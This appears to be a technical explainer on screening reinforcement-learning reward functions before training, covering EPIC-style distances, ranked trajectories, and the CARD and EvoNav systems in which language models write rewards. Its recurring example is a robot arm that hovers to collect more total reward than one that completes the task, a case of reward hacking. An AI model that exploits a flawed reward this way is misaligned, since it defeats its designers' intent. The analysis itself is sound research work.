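Training exposed the fault because a learning algorithm searches for high rewards, including those the designer assigned by mistake. A fixed sample of moves will include one that reveals the mistake only by chance or if whoever chose the sample anticipated it. This is the best argument for training a policy even when a check that takes less compute is available.

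Ranked trajectories have the same limitation. The hovering robot arm has a return of 160, compared with 125 for an arm that sinks the ball, so a single comparison would expose the faulty reward, but only if someone has a recording of an arm that hovers. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, which requires some training first. They also found that scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200 in Hungry Thirsty. That suggests a small sample can stand in for a larger one of the same kind, but behaviour that never occurs in the 1,200 would still go unnoticed.

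A reward can also be correct but too hard to learn from, like the sparse reward of 1 for sinking the ball. Its distance from the success condition is zero because the two are identical. Adding potential-based shaping could make it learnable without changing the EPIC distance. EPIC, STARC and SRRD ignore shaping by design, which is sensible for checking whether a reward specifies the right task. But this means they can't distinguish a reward that trains a policy in an hour from an equivalent one that never does.

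Judging a reward function without training a policy can also rule out a good one. For Singh and colleagues' worm-eating bird, the best reward was mostly for doing something new, and comparing it with the number of worms eaten would probably have ruled it out.

### Screening candidates before training

These weaknesses matter less if a quick check is used only to choose which rewards to train on. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses such a check in CARD, a system in which GPT-4 writes and revises reward functions. CARD always trains a policy on the first reward and stores the trajectories, sorted into successes and failures. When GPT-4 revises the reward, CARD recalculates the rewards for the stored trajectories. If the successes score higher than the failures in more than 80% of comparisons, CARD trains a new policy.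 Otherwise, it skips training and shows GPT-4 where the ranking went wrong.

On a door-unlocking task, this feedback led GPT-4 to add a large reward for finishing, and the success rate rose sharply. Over 12 manipulation tasks, CARD's rewards matched or beat those of three earlier systems, including EUREKA. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for EUREKA, though much of the difference arises because CARD writes one reward per round and EUREKA writes 16.

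CARD compares the average reward per step because successful runs usually end early, and a failed run could otherwise score higher just by lasting longer. But the learning algorithm maximises the total reward. With the bonus of 100, the arm that sinks the ball after 50 steps earns 125 in total, or 2.5 per step, and the arm that hovers for 200 steps earns 160, or 0.8 per step. The faulty reward would pass CARD's check, but comparing totals would catch the fault because hovering earns more overall.

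*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tests rewards for a robot that moves through a crowd, in stages that need increasing amounts of computation. It starts with eight candidate rewards from a language model and 1,000 stored trajectories. A simple rule ranks the trajectories, giving most weight to success, then progress, then collisions. Each reward's score is the rank correlation between this ranking and the ranking by total reward. Scoring a generation takes minutes on an ordinary processor, and the language model revises the candidates over ten generations. The model then refines them over 16 rounds of very short training, with 8,000 steps per policy, and three rounds of full training, with 10 million steps.

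To see what each stage contributed, the researchers trained full policies on the rewards that came out of it:

| Source of the reward | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% |
| EUREKA | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% |
| *EvoNav*, stored trajectories only | 90.1% | 7.6% |
| *EvoNav*, with short training | 92.9% | 5.9% |
| *EvoNav*, with full training | 93.2% | 4.5% |

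Without any training, the search did about as well as the hand-written reward. The 0.8-point difference between them is close to the margin of error. Most of the gain in success came from the short training runs. Even a little training seems to provide information that the stored trajectories lack.

Zhao and colleagues report 9.2 hours of GPU computing, compared with 36 for CARD. It isn't clear what the 9.2 hours cover, because their algorithm puts all eight candidates through every round of full training, which makes 24 long runs, but elsewhere they write that only a small subset reaches full training.

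The method also assumes that if a reward does well in a low-compute stage, it will do well in the next. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that candidates' scores have similar distributions in all three stages, but rewards can change rank even when the distribution stays the same. For example, three rewards could score 90, 92 and 94 in one stage and 94, 92 and 90 in the next. A rank correlation between the stages would test the assumption directly.

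Checking rewards before training can save time even if the check isn't very accurate. Suppose 8 of 80 candidate rewards are good, and the check passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. On average, about 22 rewards pass, and about 7 of those are good. The designer then trains about 22 policies instead of 80, and a third of them have a good reward instead of a tenth. Training then catches many of the bad rewards that passed the check.

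When the check rejects a good reward function, the mistake goes unnoticed because nobody trains a policy on that reward. The good rewards it rejects are likely to be unusual ones that work even though they rank the stored trajectories oddly. A designer can estimate how often this happens by also training policies on a few randomly chosen rejected rewards.
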